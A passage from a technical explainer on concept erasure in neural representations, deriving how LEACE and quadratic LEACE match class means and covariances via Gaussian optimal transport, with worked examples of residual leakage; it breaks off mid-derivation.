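# Quadratic concept erasure with Gaussian optimal transport: matching class means and covariances, and the problem of needing the label

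## What is left in a representation after class averages are matched

Concept erasure edits the vectors inside a machine learning model so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen attribute from them. A neural network turns each input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a list of numbers, and each later layer turns that list into another until the last layer produces an output. Each of these lists is a representation, X, as is raw input that is already a list of numbers, such as a photograph's pixel values. The attribute to erase is the concept label, Z, such as the gender of the person a text describes or the kind of object in a picture. It takes one of k values. An eraser is a function that returns an edited version of X. It should make Z unpredictable while changing X as little as possible, because X also carries information that people want to keep.

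To test whether Z is still predictable after the edit, researchers train a probe, a classifier that predicts labels from representations. Whatever the probe can still predict about Z is leakage. The amount of leakage depends on the probe, because a linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the coordinates and add a constant, while even a small neural network can fit far more complicated rules. A claim that an eraser "removes" a concept therefore means little without a statement of which probes fail to predict it.

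The points of class i have a mean m_i, which is their average vector, and a covariance matrix Σ_i. The diagonal of Σ_i holds the variance of each coordinate within the class, and the other entries measure how each pair of coordinates varies together. A mean m and covariance Σ completely determine a Gaussian distribution, written N(m, Σ), which is a bell curve in one dimension and an ellipsoidal cloud in several. Real representations are rarely Gaussian, but the Gaussian case shows most clearly what the mean and covariance each reveal about the class.

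### Why people erase concepts

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, give two motives for erasing a concept, fairness and interpretability. Someone who trains a classifier on biographies, for example, may want its decisions not to depend on gender. Erasing gender from the vectors is a way to pursue that without retraining the model that produced them. Privacy is a related motive. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, consider a hospital that shares vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can learn to detect a collapsed lung. Recipients may also be able to tell from the vectors whether a patient has a chest tube, which is private information and evidence of past invasive treatment.

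Interpretability research uses erasure as an experiment. If a model uses a concept, deleting that concept from its internal vectors should change what the model does. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, measures a concept's effect as the difference between the model's predictions from the original and erased vectors. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) applies the same eraser to a cruder concept, whether a representation is politically inclined.

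Such an experiment should use the smallest edit that erases the concept, partly because almost any damage to a network's internals will worsen its output. An eraser that changes more than necessary therefore makes every concept look important.

### Linear guardedness and the LEACE formula

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) starts from a precise definition of when linear probes fail. A linear predictor has the form η(x) = b + Wx, with one output per class. X *linearly guards* Z if, for every non-negative loss that is convex in the prediction, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is one such loss. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) introduced the idea of guardedness, defining it through the information that a restricted family of classifiers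 can extract.

Belrose and colleagues proved that linear guardedness holds exactly when all the class means are equal. For any linear predictor and convex loss, Jensen's inequality implies that the predictor's average loss over a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If the class means are equal, the predictor gives the same output at all of them, so it can't beat the best constant predictor. For the converse, they use cross-entropy loss. If a constant predictor is optimal, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights must be zero there, which forces each class mean to equal the overall mean.

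Many edits equalise the means. (Replacing every vector with zero is one of them.) LEACE is the affine edit, meaning a linear map plus a shift, that does so with the smallest expected squared change:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu)$$

Here μ is the mean of all the data, and W is the inverse square root of the covariance of all the data, Σ_X. The matrix P projects orthogonally onto the directions in which WX correlates with the label, and W⁺ undoes W. (Where Σ_X is singular, pseudoinverses stand in for inverses.)

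Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts the mean and *whitens* the vector, which stretches and rotates the data so that it has unit variance in every direction and no correlations. It then takes the part of the whitened vector that lies in the label's directions (at most k − 1 of them), converts that part back to the original units, and subtracts it from x. This operation is also called "whiten, project out, unwhiten".

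For two classes the algebra simplifies. With δ = m_1 − m_2 and an invertible Σ_X,

$$r(x) = x - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma_X^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma_X^{-1}\delta}$$

so every point slides parallel to the line that joins the two class means, by an amount that depends on a single linear score.

A small example from Belrose and colleagues shows how whitening can make the edit smaller. Let the first coordinate and the label be independent coin flips, each −1 or +1, and let the second coordinate be their sum. All the information about the label is in the second coordinate. A simple way to erase it is to set that coordinate to zero, which gives an expected squared change of 2. LEACE replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first, which is the best prediction of it that doesn't use the label. This reduces the expected squared change to 1.

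Fitting the formula requires labelled data, but applying it does not, because r is the same function of x for every class. The theorem is exact only for the distribution from which the means and covariances came. In practice people estimate these from a sample, and He and colleagues point out that guardedness then holds on that sample but not necessarily on new points.

In the 2023 paper's experiments on vectors from BERT, an early Google language model, logistic regression could predict gender from biographies only at chance after the edit. The accuracy of a profession classifier fell only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gap in true positive rates between the genders fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting that classifier on the erased vectors raised the gap back to 0.158. This is probably because the genders can have equal means over the whole population but different means within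 a profession, a problem that He and colleagues later analysed.

To measure how much a language model depends on parts of speech, the team erased part-of-speech information at every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Its loss at predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An older eraser that ignores correlations between coordinates raised it to 3.24, so that method would have led researchers to overestimate the dependence.

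### What equal means leave behind

In a one-dimensional example with two equally likely classes, the narrow class follows N(0, 1) and the wide class follows N(0, 4), so their standard deviations are 1 and 2. Because both means are zero, LEACE returns every point unchanged, and a logistic probe trained to its optimum gives each class a probability of one half for every input.

Yet a point at 3 almost certainly came from the wide class. The ratio of the narrow density to the wide one at x is

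$$\frac{p_{\text{narrow}}(x)}{p_{\text{wide}}(x)} = 2\,e^{-3x^2/8}$$

which equals 1 when x² = (8/3) ln 2, or |x| ≈ 1.36. The rule "wide if |x| > 1.36, otherwise narrow" is right about 82.6% of the narrow points and 49.7% of the wide ones, for an overall accuracy of 66.1%. Because it picks the likelier class at every x, no rule does better.

A trained logistic probe is at chance on this data, but other linear rules can do better. In the example, the one-sided cut "wide if x > 1.36" scores 58.1%. Guardedness is a statement about loss, and Ravfogel and colleagues warn that a loss close to the trivial one does not imply low accuracy. A classifier that always gives the correct label a probability barely above one half has such a loss and perfect accuracy.

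Skewed data can make the discrepancy much worse. Suppose one class takes the value 1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise, and the other class is its mirror image. Both means are zero, so linear guardedness holds. A linear probe can't lower its expected loss by using x, and the optimal logistic probe is constant. But thresholding x at zero still identifies the class correctly 90% of the time.

The 66.1% accuracy comes from a single coordinate, and representations have hundreds or thousands. If each class has two independent coordinates with the same variances as before, the best rule thresholds the sum of their squares and reaches 73.6%. With ten coordinates, it reaches 93.4%. The class means are equal in every case. Real coordinates are not independent, and their variances don't all differ this much between classes, so these figures don't predict the leakage in any particular model. But they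 show that differences that look weak in each direction can add up.

Two classes can also have the same variance in every coordinate and still be distinguishable. Ravfogel and colleagues use a picture with four clusters, one in each quadrant of the plane. If opposite quadrants share a label and the clusters are placed symmetrically, both classes have mean zero and the same variance along each axis. But the covariance between the two coordinates is positive in one class and negative in the other. The product x₁x₂ separates the classes perfectly.

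They used the picture to show that a linear classifier with four outputs can identify the quadrant, which determines the label. They then tested this on BERT vectors from which an earlier linear eraser had removed gender. Classifiers with only four to eight outputs, trained adversarially to recover gender, recovered almost all of the gender information. More recent work treats this kind of leakage as a known limit of the linear method. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) gives it as the reason to look beyond LEACE. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports both the linear leakage and the leakage that a small neural network finds, so that readers don't mistake low linear leakage for complete removal.

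Both the sum of squares and the product x₁x₂ are quadratic functions of the representation, and this is no accident. For two Gaussian classes, the logarithm of the ratio of their densities is

$$\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,x^\top\!\left(\Sigma_1^{-1}-\Sigma_2^{-1}\right)x + \left(\Sigma_1^{-1}m_1-\Sigma_2^{-1}m_2\right)^\top x + c$$

where c does not depend on x. The best possible classifier compares this quantity with a threshold. If the covariances are equal, the first term vanishes and the best classifier is linear, which is the situation where LEACE erases everything. If the means are equal and the covariances are not, the first term survives, and a quadratic probe can exploit it. Making both statistics equal reduces the whole expression to a constant. Covariance is therefore the natural thing to match after the mean, and the case for matching it does not rest entirely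 on the Gaussian assumption, since equal means and covariances defeat quadratic predictors in the same sense in which equal means defeat linear ones.

Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, derived QLEACE (quadratic LEACE), an eraser that applies a different affine map to each class. The maps give all classes the same mean and covariance while minimizing the expected squared change to the data. Applying QLEACE requires knowing each point's label, and it backfired in some of their experiments, where networks ended up predicting the label better from the erased images than from the originals.

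## What equal means and covariances guarantee, and what they do not

LEACE has a precise target because linear probes fail exactly when the class means are equal. Quirke and Belrose give QLEACE an equally precise target for quadratic probes by extending the two linear theorems to polynomials of any degree.

### Polynomial predictors and the two theorems

A *polynomial predictor* of degree N takes a representation x with d coordinates and returns k scores, one per class. Each score is a polynomial of degree at most N in the coordinates of x. Degree 1 gives the linear predictors. At degree 2, the score for class j is

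$$\eta_j(x) = x^\top A_j\, x + w_j^\top x + b_j$$

where the matrix A_j weights products of pairs of coordinates, the vector w_j weights single coordinates, and b_j is a constant. The log density ratio of two Gaussian classes has this form.

The relevant statistics for these predictors are moments, where a moment of order n is the average of a product of n coordinates, with repeats allowed. If class i has mean m_i and covariance Σ_i, its first-order moments are the entries of m_i and its second-order moments are the entries of Σ_i + m_i m_iᵀ. Two classes therefore have the same moments of orders 1 and 2 exactly when they have the same mean and covariance.

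The sufficiency theorem (Theorem 2.2) applies when the loss is convex in the prediction and each class has the same moments of orders 1 to N as the data as a whole. Under these conditions, no polynomial predictor of degree N achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction.

The necessity theorem (Theorem 2.3) gives a converse under different conditions on the loss. If a constant predictor achieves the lowest expected loss among polynomial predictors of degree N, then all classes have the same moments up to order N. The theorem requires the loss to have bounded partial derivatives. On points from classes other than j, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of class j must also never be zero and must not depend on which of those classes a point belongs to.

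For N = 2, X *quadratically guards* Z if, for every non-negative convex loss, no quadratic predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. Cross-entropy is convex and meets the conditions of the necessity theorem, so quadratic guardedness holds exactly when all classes have the same mean and the same covariance. Any shared mean and covariance satisfies this condition, so QLEACE chooses them to keep the edit small.

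### Why the moments decide it

The sufficiency proof starts from Jensen's inequality, as the linear one did. A predictor's average loss over class i is at least the loss at its average score for that class. For a quadratic score, that average is

$$\mathbb{E}[\eta_j(X)\mid Z=i] = \operatorname{tr}\!\big(A_j(\Sigma_i + m_i m_i^\top)\big) + w_j^\top m_i + b_j$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The class enters the right-hand side only through its mean and covariance. If all classes share these, the average scores form the same vector c for every class. The predictor's expected loss is then at least that of the constant prediction c, which can't be lower than that of the best constant. A higher degree adds terms with higher moments to the formula, but the argument stays the same.

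The result also follows from the linear theory. A quadratic predictor is a linear predictor on a longer list of features, which contains the coordinates of x and all their pairwise products. Quadratic guardedness of x is therefore linear guardedness of that list. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues prove that linear guardedness holds exactly when every linear score has the same average in each class, so the same equivalence holds for quadratic scores. The guarantee does not extend to cubic predictors, because the list contains no products of three coordinates. Belrose and colleagues mention a similar limit in earlier erasers based on kernels, which are another way of choosing a longer list of features. An eraser built for one kernel protected poorly against others.

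For necessity, cross-entropy shows the idea most simply. The best constant predictor gives each class a probability p_j equal to its frequency. As in the linear case, the gradient of the expected loss must be zero there if no quadratic predictor does better. For the matrix A_j, the derivative is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_j - \mathbf{1}[Z=j])\,XX^\top\big] = p_j\big(\mathbb{E}[XX^\top] - \mathbb{E}[XX^\top\mid Z=j]\big)$$

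This derivative is zero only if class j has the same second moments as the whole dataset, and the derivative with respect to w_j is zero only if the means match too. If the second moments differed at all, a small step in A_j would lower the loss. The general proof has the same structure. It uses the condition on b_j to eliminate one derivative of the loss and then divides by another, which must therefore be nonzero.

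Because of this condition on the loss, a hinge-loss probe that learns nothing does not prove that the class means are equal. The hinge loss, which support vector machines minimize, is max(0, 1 − ys), where y is the class (+1 or −1) and s is the score. Suppose 90% of points are positive, and x is 1 for 60% of the positive points and 40% of the negative ones, and −1 for the rest. The class means are then 0.2 and −0.2, but the positive class is more likely at both values of x, so a constant score of 1 minimizes the hinge loss. A support vector machine would ignore x here, although a logistic probe could use it.

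### Gaussian classes and all the others

If every class is exactly Gaussian after the edit, equal means and covariances give all classes the same distribution, so X is independent of Z. No probe of any kind can beat a guess from the class frequencies, under any loss. (The vector as a whole has to be Gaussian within each class. It isn't enough that each coordinate is.)

If the classes aren't Gaussian, their third and higher moments can still differ after their means and covariances match. For example, one class might have a long left tail and another a long right tail. QLEACE's affine maps can't remove such differences in general. In one dimension, shifting and stretching the data leave its skewness unchanged, and reflecting the data only flips the sign.

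By these theorems, a cubic eraser would have to match the third moments as well. A vector with 768 coordinates, the size the standard BERT model produces, has about 295,000 distinct second moments and about 76 million distinct third moments. Estimating the third moments for every class would take far more data, and the eraser would need nonlinear maps.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* argues that maps which match means and covariances do not guarantee protection from nonlinear probes, so it aims to make the representation fully independent of the label instead. The method trains a neural network to compress each representation and penalizes a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only when the compressed representation is independent of the label. Its guarantee applies to a network that achieves independence on the whole population, which training on a finite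 sample may not produce. Belrose and colleagues conjecture in *LEACE* that stopping every nonlinear probe without destroying the data is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They point out that, in the worst case, a representation could contain the label in encrypted form.

### Guarding a loss is different from guarding accuracy

Accuracy corresponds to a loss of 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. This loss jumps when the score crosses the decision threshold, so it isn't convex. Jensen's inequality fails for it, and the sufficiency theorem doesn't apply.

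The following example, constructed for this reference, shows how much that can matter. Two equally common classes lie on a line. Class 0 is −1 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. Class 1 is 2 with probability 1/5 and −1/2 with probability 4/5. Class 1 has mean 2/5 − 2/5 = 0 and variance 4/5 + 1/5 = 1, the same as class 0. Because the means and variances already match, QLEACE would leave the data unchanged.

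The rule "class 1 if −0.75 < x < 0.5" assigns x to class 1 exactly when the quadratic q(x) = (x + 0.75)(x − 0.5) is negative.

| Class | x | Share of the class | q(x) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1/2 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.875 | 0 |
| 1 | −1/2 | 4/5 | −0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/5 | 4.125 | 0 (wrong) |

The rule is right on all of class 0 and on four fifths of class 1, for an accuracy of 90%. Yet the average of q is 0.625 in both classes, as quadratic guardedness requires. The rule is wrong only at x = 2, where the score is large enough to cancel the difference that the other points would create between the class averages.

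Cross-entropy penalizes that error heavily. A probe that uses q as its log-odds for class 0 has a loss of about 0.86, while a constant prediction of one half has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69315. Dividing q by 100 keeps the accuracy at 90% and lowers the loss to 0.69317, which is still slightly above log 2. No other quadratic achieves a loss below log 2 either.

The necessity theorem implies that some cubic predictor beats the constant, because the third moments are 0 for class 0 and 1.5 for class 1. The cubic (x + 0.75)(x − 0.75)(x − 1.5) is positive at both points of class 1 and negative at both points of class 0, so a probe can bring its cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero by multiplying this cubic by a large enough number.

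Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) study the same mismatch between loss and accuracy outside concept erasure in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*. They construct one-dimensional data on which some linear rule makes few errors, but training on a convex loss finds one that makes many. Most of the positive class sits at a small positive value M, a fraction ν of it sits at −1, and the negative class is the mirror image. The rule "positive if x > 0" is wrong only on the fraction ν. But if M is small enough, the few distant points dominate the loss, and the trained predictor gets the sign backwards and misclassifies all the other points. At M = ν/(1 − ν), the near and distant points balance and the class means are equal. With ν = 0.1, this is the earlier skewed example with values 1 and −9, divided by nine.

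For many common losses, including cross-entropy, minimizing the loss also maximizes accuracy if the family of predictors contains the best possible one. This is why equal moments are safe for Gaussian classes, where the best predictor after erasure is a constant. In the four-point example, the best predictor makes no errors, and no quadratic approximates it well.

Quadratic guardedness still puts some limit on accuracy. Ben-David and colleagues use the fact that, for scores between −B and B, the hinge loss is at most B + 1 times the *margin error*, the share of points that a score gets wrong or gets right by less than 1. With two equally common classes, the best constant score has a hinge loss of 1, and under guardedness no quadratic score can have a lower one. So the margin error of a quadratic rule must be at least 1/(B + 1). A quadratic rule that gets nine points in ten right by at least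 1 must have scores that reach at least 9 in size. The score (8x² − 5)/3 meets this limit exactly on the four-point data, where it equals 1 at both points of class 0, −1 at x = −1/2, and 9 at x = 2. Quadratic rules can therefore be more accurate when the data contains a few extreme values.

Matching enough higher moments makes two classes nearly indistinguishable to quadratic rules, at least for some distributions. Diakonikolas, Kane and Nelson (2009), in *Bounded Independence Fools Degree-2 Threshold Functions*, study rules given by the sign of a quadratic, on vectors whose coordinates are all −1 or 1. They consider distributions in which any r coordinates behave like independent fair coin flips, so all moments up to order r match those of fully independent flips. If r is of order ε⁻⁹, up to logarithmic factors, the average output of every such rule is within ε of its value for fully independent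 flips, however many coordinates there are. If two classes both met this condition, every such rule would therefore have nearly the same average output on each.

The result extends to Gaussian coordinates, but it is impractical because ε⁻⁹ is a billion for ε = 0.1. Even for linear rules, earlier work cited in the same paper puts the required r at about 1/ε², or on the order of a hundred for the same ε. Matching means and covariances covers only two orders, far fewer than either figure.

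Limiting how accurate a predictor can be requires a guarantee stated in terms of accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues define one separately, called *accuracy-based guardedness*, which requires that no predictor in the chosen family exceed the accuracy of the best constant predictor by more than ε. For linear predictors and two equally common groups, they prove that this also limits how differently a two-way linear classifier for another task can treat the groups. The gap between the groups' decision rates, summed over the two decisions, is at most 4ε. Equal means and covariances give no comparable bound with a small ε, since the quadratic rule in the example assigns 80% of one class and none of the other to class 1.

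The theorems also don't guarantee anything about ranking. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, with ties counted as half. He and colleagues note that a linear score can still be informative by this measure when the means are equal, as can a quadratic score when the covariances are equal. In the example, q ranks class 0 above class 1 in 80% of pairs.

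### What to write down before erasing

Ravfogel and colleagues advise choosing an intervention with a specific adversary in mind and considering how people will later use the modified representations. For a quadratic eraser, this means first specifying which class of probes it must stop. The theorems can support a claim of protection against quadratic predictors on the layer's output, but not against neural networks unless the user has good reason to think the classes are Gaussian. In the hospital example, He and colleagues allow the attacker any kind of model, so a quadratic guarantee would cover only some of the attacks they worry about.

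The loss should be stated alongside the probe class. If the harm comes from individual decisions, such as flagging a patient as having had a chest tube, accuracy or ranking is the relevant measure, and the user has to test it directly on data not used to fit the eraser. He and colleagues note that on the data used to fit LEACE, an optimal logistic probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction. The same reasoning applies to quadratic probes after QLEACE.

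The user should also record whether the model that takes the erased vectors as input will be retrained on them. Retraining doesn't change how well a model in the guarded class can predict Z, because the theorem covers every setting of its parameters, but it makes a large difference for a neural network. A frozen network applies the function it learned from the original data, so the user can run it on erased vectors and measure what it reveals, but a retrained network can adapt to any differences that remain in the third and higher moments. In the hospital example, an attacker who knows the chest-tube status of some patients can train on their erased vectors without access to the eraser.

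## Deriving the map for each class and their common target

QLEACE moves all classes to a shared mean and covariance, choosing both this target and the map for each class to minimize the expected squared change. Both choices come from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving its points as little as possible.

### Moving one distribution onto another

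Suppose half of a class's points are at 0 and half at 2, and they must be moved so that half are at 1 and half at 3. Moving every point up by 1 does this with an average squared distance of 1. Sending the points at 0 to 3 and the points at 2 to 1 gives the same final distribution, but with an average squared distance of (9 + 1)/2 = 5. Each of these is a *transport map*, a function T that sends every point x to a single destination T(x) so that the moved points follow the target distribution. The *Monge problem* is to find the transport map with the lowest expected cost, where the cost here is the squared distance between x and T(x).

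For some pairs of distributions no transport map exists. A map sends all the points at one location to the same place, so it can't spread a single spike into a bell curve. The Wasserstein-2 distance therefore allows points that start together to separate:

$$W_2^2(P,Q) = \min\, \mathbb{E}\,\|X-Y\|^2$$

The minimum is over all joint distributions of X and Y in which X follows P and Y follows Q. In the example, W₂ is 1.

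If P has a density, splitting is unnecessary. This is part of Brenier's theorem, which *CyclOT* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses as the basis for training neural networks to find transport maps. By the same theorem, the best map is unique and is the gradient of a convex function. In one dimension, the map is therefore increasing, so points keep their order and the lowest tenth of P becomes the lowest tenth of Q. A linear map x ↦ Ax is the gradient of a convex function when A is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Such a matrix stretches or shrinks the data along perpendicular axes without also rotating it.

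### The nearest variable that is independent of the label

Complete erasure would mean finding the variable X′, computed from X and Z, that is independent of Z and has the smallest expected squared distance from X. Xu and Strohmer (2022), in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, solved the more general problem of predicting some quantity from X and a sensitive attribute Z when the prediction must be independent of Z. Erasure is the case where that quantity is X itself.

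Xu and colleagues restate the argument for two groups, and it works the same way for k classes. Independence means that X′ has the same distribution ν in every class. Fix some candidate ν, and let class i have distribution P_i and make up a share λ_i of the data. The points of class i have to move from P_i to ν, which costs at least W₂²(P_i, ν). Because the eraser knows the label, it can choose the map for each class separately, so the lowest total cost for this ν is

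$$\sum_{i=1}^k \lambda_i\, W_2^2(P_i, \nu)$$

The distribution ν that minimizes this sum is, by definition, the Wasserstein-2 barycenter of the classes, so the nearest variable to X that is independent of Z has this barycenter as its distribution.

The barycenter generalizes the ordinary average, since the mean of a set of points minimizes the average squared distance to them. The barycenter differs from the distribution of the pooled data. If two classes have bell curves of the same shape, centred at −5 and 5, the pooled data has two humps, while the barycenter (with equal weights) is a single bell curve centred at 0.

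In *The Monge optimal transport barycenter problem*, Lipnick, Tabak and colleagues (2026) prove the equivalence for continuous as well as discrete labels, provided the optimal pairings are maps. They use the minimum transport cost to measure how much of the variation in X the label Z explains. This cost is zero if X is already independent of Z and largest if Z completely determines X.

The same idea has uses outside fairness. *Clustering, factor discovery and optimal transport* (Yang and Tabak, 2020) discusses gene expression data that laboratories process in batches, where differences between batches can hide the biology. Moving every batch to the barycenter merges them into one dataset with as little distortion as possible.

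### The Gaussian distance and the Gaussian map

For general distributions in many dimensions, the barycenter is hard to compute. For Gaussians there are formulas. Write Σ^{1/2} for the symmetric matrix with non-negative eigenvalues whose square is Σ. The squared distance between two Gaussians is

$$W_2^2 = \|m_1-m_2\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_1 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_2 - 2\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}$$

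The first term comes from moving the mean, and the rest comes from changing the covariance. *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices* (Bhatia, Jain and Lim, 2017) studies the covariance part as a distance between matrices that also appears in quantum information. In one dimension the formula reduces to (m_1 − m_2)² + (σ_1 − σ_2)², where σ_1 and σ_2 are the standard deviations.

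To carry a Gaussian with mean m_i and invertible covariance Σ_i to one with mean m and covariance S, the best map is x ↦ A_i(x − m_i) + m, with

$$A_i = \Sigma_i^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_i^{1/2}\, S\, \Sigma_i^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_i^{-1/2}$$

The new covariance is A_iΣ_iA_i, because A_i is symmetric. When we substitute the formula for A_i, the inner factors of Σ_i cancel, the two square roots multiply to give Σ_i^{1/2}SΣ_i^{1/2}, and the outer factors of Σ_i^{-1/2} reduce this to S. Since A_i also has no negative eigenvalues, no other map to the same target moves points a smaller mean squared distance, by Brenier's theorem. *Averaging on the Bures-Wasserstein manifold* (2021) expresses A_i as the geometric mean of Σ_i^{-1} and S. In one dimension, A_i is s/σ_i, the target standard deviation divided by the original one.

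### Why the same map is best for classes of any shape

Real classes aren't Gaussian, but QLEACE only has to give each class a particular mean and covariance. The Gaussian map is optimal for that task whatever the class's distribution.

To see why, set the means to zero, since moving the mean adds a fixed cost. Let X have covariance Σ_i, let Y be any variable with covariance S, and assume that S is invertible too. For any points x and y,

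$$0 \le (y-A_ix)^\top A_i^{-1}(y-A_ix) = y^\top A_i^{-1}y - 2x^\top y + x^\top A_i x$$

Taking expectations gives 2E[XᵀY] ≤ tr(A_iΣ_i) + tr(A_i⁻¹S). Because S = A_iΣ_iA_i, both terms on the right equal tr(A_iΣ_i), so

$$\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_i + \operatorname{tr}S - 2\,\mathbb{E}[X^\top Y] \;\ge\; \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_i + \operatorname{tr}S - 2\operatorname{tr}(A_i\Sigma_i)$$

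The right-hand side is the squared distance between the two Gaussians, and it depends on X and Y only through their covariances. Equality holds only if Y = A_iX with probability one. So any nonlinear or random edit that produces covariance S moves points farther, in mean squared distance, than the affine map does.

The inequality is known as Gelbrich's bound. It relies on being able to pair X with Y in any way. *Adapted Optimal Transport between Filtered Gaussian Processes* (2026) gives a counterexample for a kind of transport between time series that must respect the order of events.

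### Theorem 2.6 step by step

Quirke and Belrose state the QLEACE problem as two nested minimizations:

$$\min_{m,\,S}\ \sum_{i=1}^k \lambda_i \min_{Q_i}\, W_2^2(P_i, Q_i)$$

where each Q_i must have mean m and covariance S. Each class has its own final distribution Q_i, and these distributions may differ in every other respect. This is the difference from complete erasure, where all the Q_i must be the same.

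For fixed m and S, the inner problem is to find the Q_i with the smallest mean squared displacement. By Gelbrich's bound, this displacement is at least that of optimal transport between Gaussians with the same means and covariances, and the affine map attains the bound.

The outer problem is then to choose m and S to minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^k \lambda_i\, W_2^2\big(\mathcal N(m_i,\Sigma_i),\, \mathcal N(m,S)\big)$$

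This is the barycenter problem for Gaussian classes, except that it considers only Gaussian candidates. The restriction makes no difference, because the barycenter of Gaussians is itself Gaussian. The best m and S are therefore its mean m̄ and covariance Σ̄, and the class maps are

$$T_i(x) = A_i(x-m_i)+\bar m, \qquad A_i = \Sigma_i^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_i^{1/2}\,\bar\Sigma\,\Sigma_i^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_i^{-1/2}$$

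Yang and Tabak had already used these maps for Gaussian classes. Theorem 2.6 shows that they are also the best maps for non-Gaussian classes when only the means and covariances have to match.

The means enter the outer problem only through Σ λ_i‖m_i − m‖², so m̄ = Σ λ_i m_i, which is the mean of all the data. For the covariance, let B_i = A_i⁻¹ be the matrix that carries the target back to class i. A small change dS in the target covariance changes the total cost by tr((I − Σ λ_iB_i) dS). At the minimum this must be zero for every dS, so

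$$\sum_{i=1}^k \lambda_i B_i = I$$

Geometrically, if the means are equal, every target point is the weighted average of its counterparts in the classes. B_i has the same form as A_i with the two covariances exchanged. Substituting it and multiplying by S^{1/2} on both sides gives the barycenter equation

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^k \lambda_i\big(S^{1/2}\Sigma_i S^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}$$

The objective is convex in S, so any solution to the equation minimizes it. If the class covariances are invertible, the equation has exactly one positive definite solution. S appears on both sides, and there is usually no closed form for three or more classes, so Quirke and Belrose use a fixed-point algorithm from *A fixed-point approach to barycenters in Wasserstein space* (Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues, 2015).

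Taking the trace of the barycenter equation also gives a simple formula for the size of the edit:

$$\mathbb{E}\|X'-X\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_X - \operatorname{tr}\bar\Sigma$$

where Σ_X is the covariance of all the data. The expected squared edit is exactly the total variance that the data loses. It is also a lower bound on the cost of complete erasure, since an eraser that makes X′ independent of Z must match the first two moments along with everything else.

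### In one dimension, standard deviations average

If each class is one-dimensional, the barycenter equation is S = √S · Σ λ_iσ_i, so the target standard deviation, √S = Σ λ_iσ_i, is the weighted average of the class standard deviations. Yang and Tabak state the same result for round Gaussian classes in any number of dimensions.

For the narrow and wide classes N(0, 1) and N(0, 4), with equal weights, the target standard deviation is 1.5. QLEACE multiplies every narrow point by 1.5 and every wide point by 0.75. The expected squared edit is 0.25, and the total variance falls from 2.5 to 2.25, matching the formula. Both classes now follow N(0, 2.25), so no rule can identify the class better than chance, including the one that was right 66.1% of the time before the edit.

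Averaging the variances would have given a target variance of 2.5 and moved points by a mean squared distance of about 0.257, slightly more than the minimum. The difference grows as the classes' standard deviations move further apart. With standard deviations of 1 and 10, averaging the variances gives a mean squared distance about 13% larger than averaging the standard deviations.

In higher dimensions, averaging the matrices Σ_i^{1/2} and squaring the result gives the right target if the class covariances share principal axes, but generally not otherwise.

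### A two-dimensional example

Take two equally common Gaussian classes with mean zero and covariances

$$\Sigma_1 = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_2 = \begin{pmatrix}2.5&1.5\\1.5&2.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Σ_2 is Σ_1 rotated by 45 degrees, so both classes are ellipses of the same size and shape. LEACE leaves the data unchanged because the means are equal. The best quadratic rule identifies the class correctly about 65.5% of the time.

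With only two classes, the target has a closed form. Xu and colleagues describe *displacement interpolation*, in which each point travels in a straight line towards its counterpart in the other distribution. With equal weights, the barycenter is where all the points have gone half way. So the first step is to find the matrix A that carries class 1 all the way to class 2. It requires the square root of

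$$\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2} = \begin{pmatrix}10&3\\3&2.5\end{pmatrix}$$

A positive definite 2 × 2 matrix M has the square root (M + √(det M) I)/√(tr M + 2√(det M)). Here det M = 16 and tr M = 12.5, so the divisor is √20.5 ≈ 4.528 and

$$M^{1/2} \approx \begin{pmatrix}3.092&0.663\\0.663&1.436\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \Sigma_1^{-1/2}M^{1/2}\Sigma_1^{-1/2} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.773&0.331\\0.331&1.436\end{pmatrix}$$

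Going half way means averaging A with the identity matrix. Class 2 travels in the opposite direction, so its map is the average of A⁻¹ and the identity:

$$T_1 \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.887&0.166\\0.166&1.218\end{pmatrix}, \qquad T_2 \approx \begin{pmatrix}1.218&-0.166\\-0.166&0.887\end{pmatrix}$$

Both T_1Σ_1T_1 and T_2Σ_2T_2 give the same covariance,

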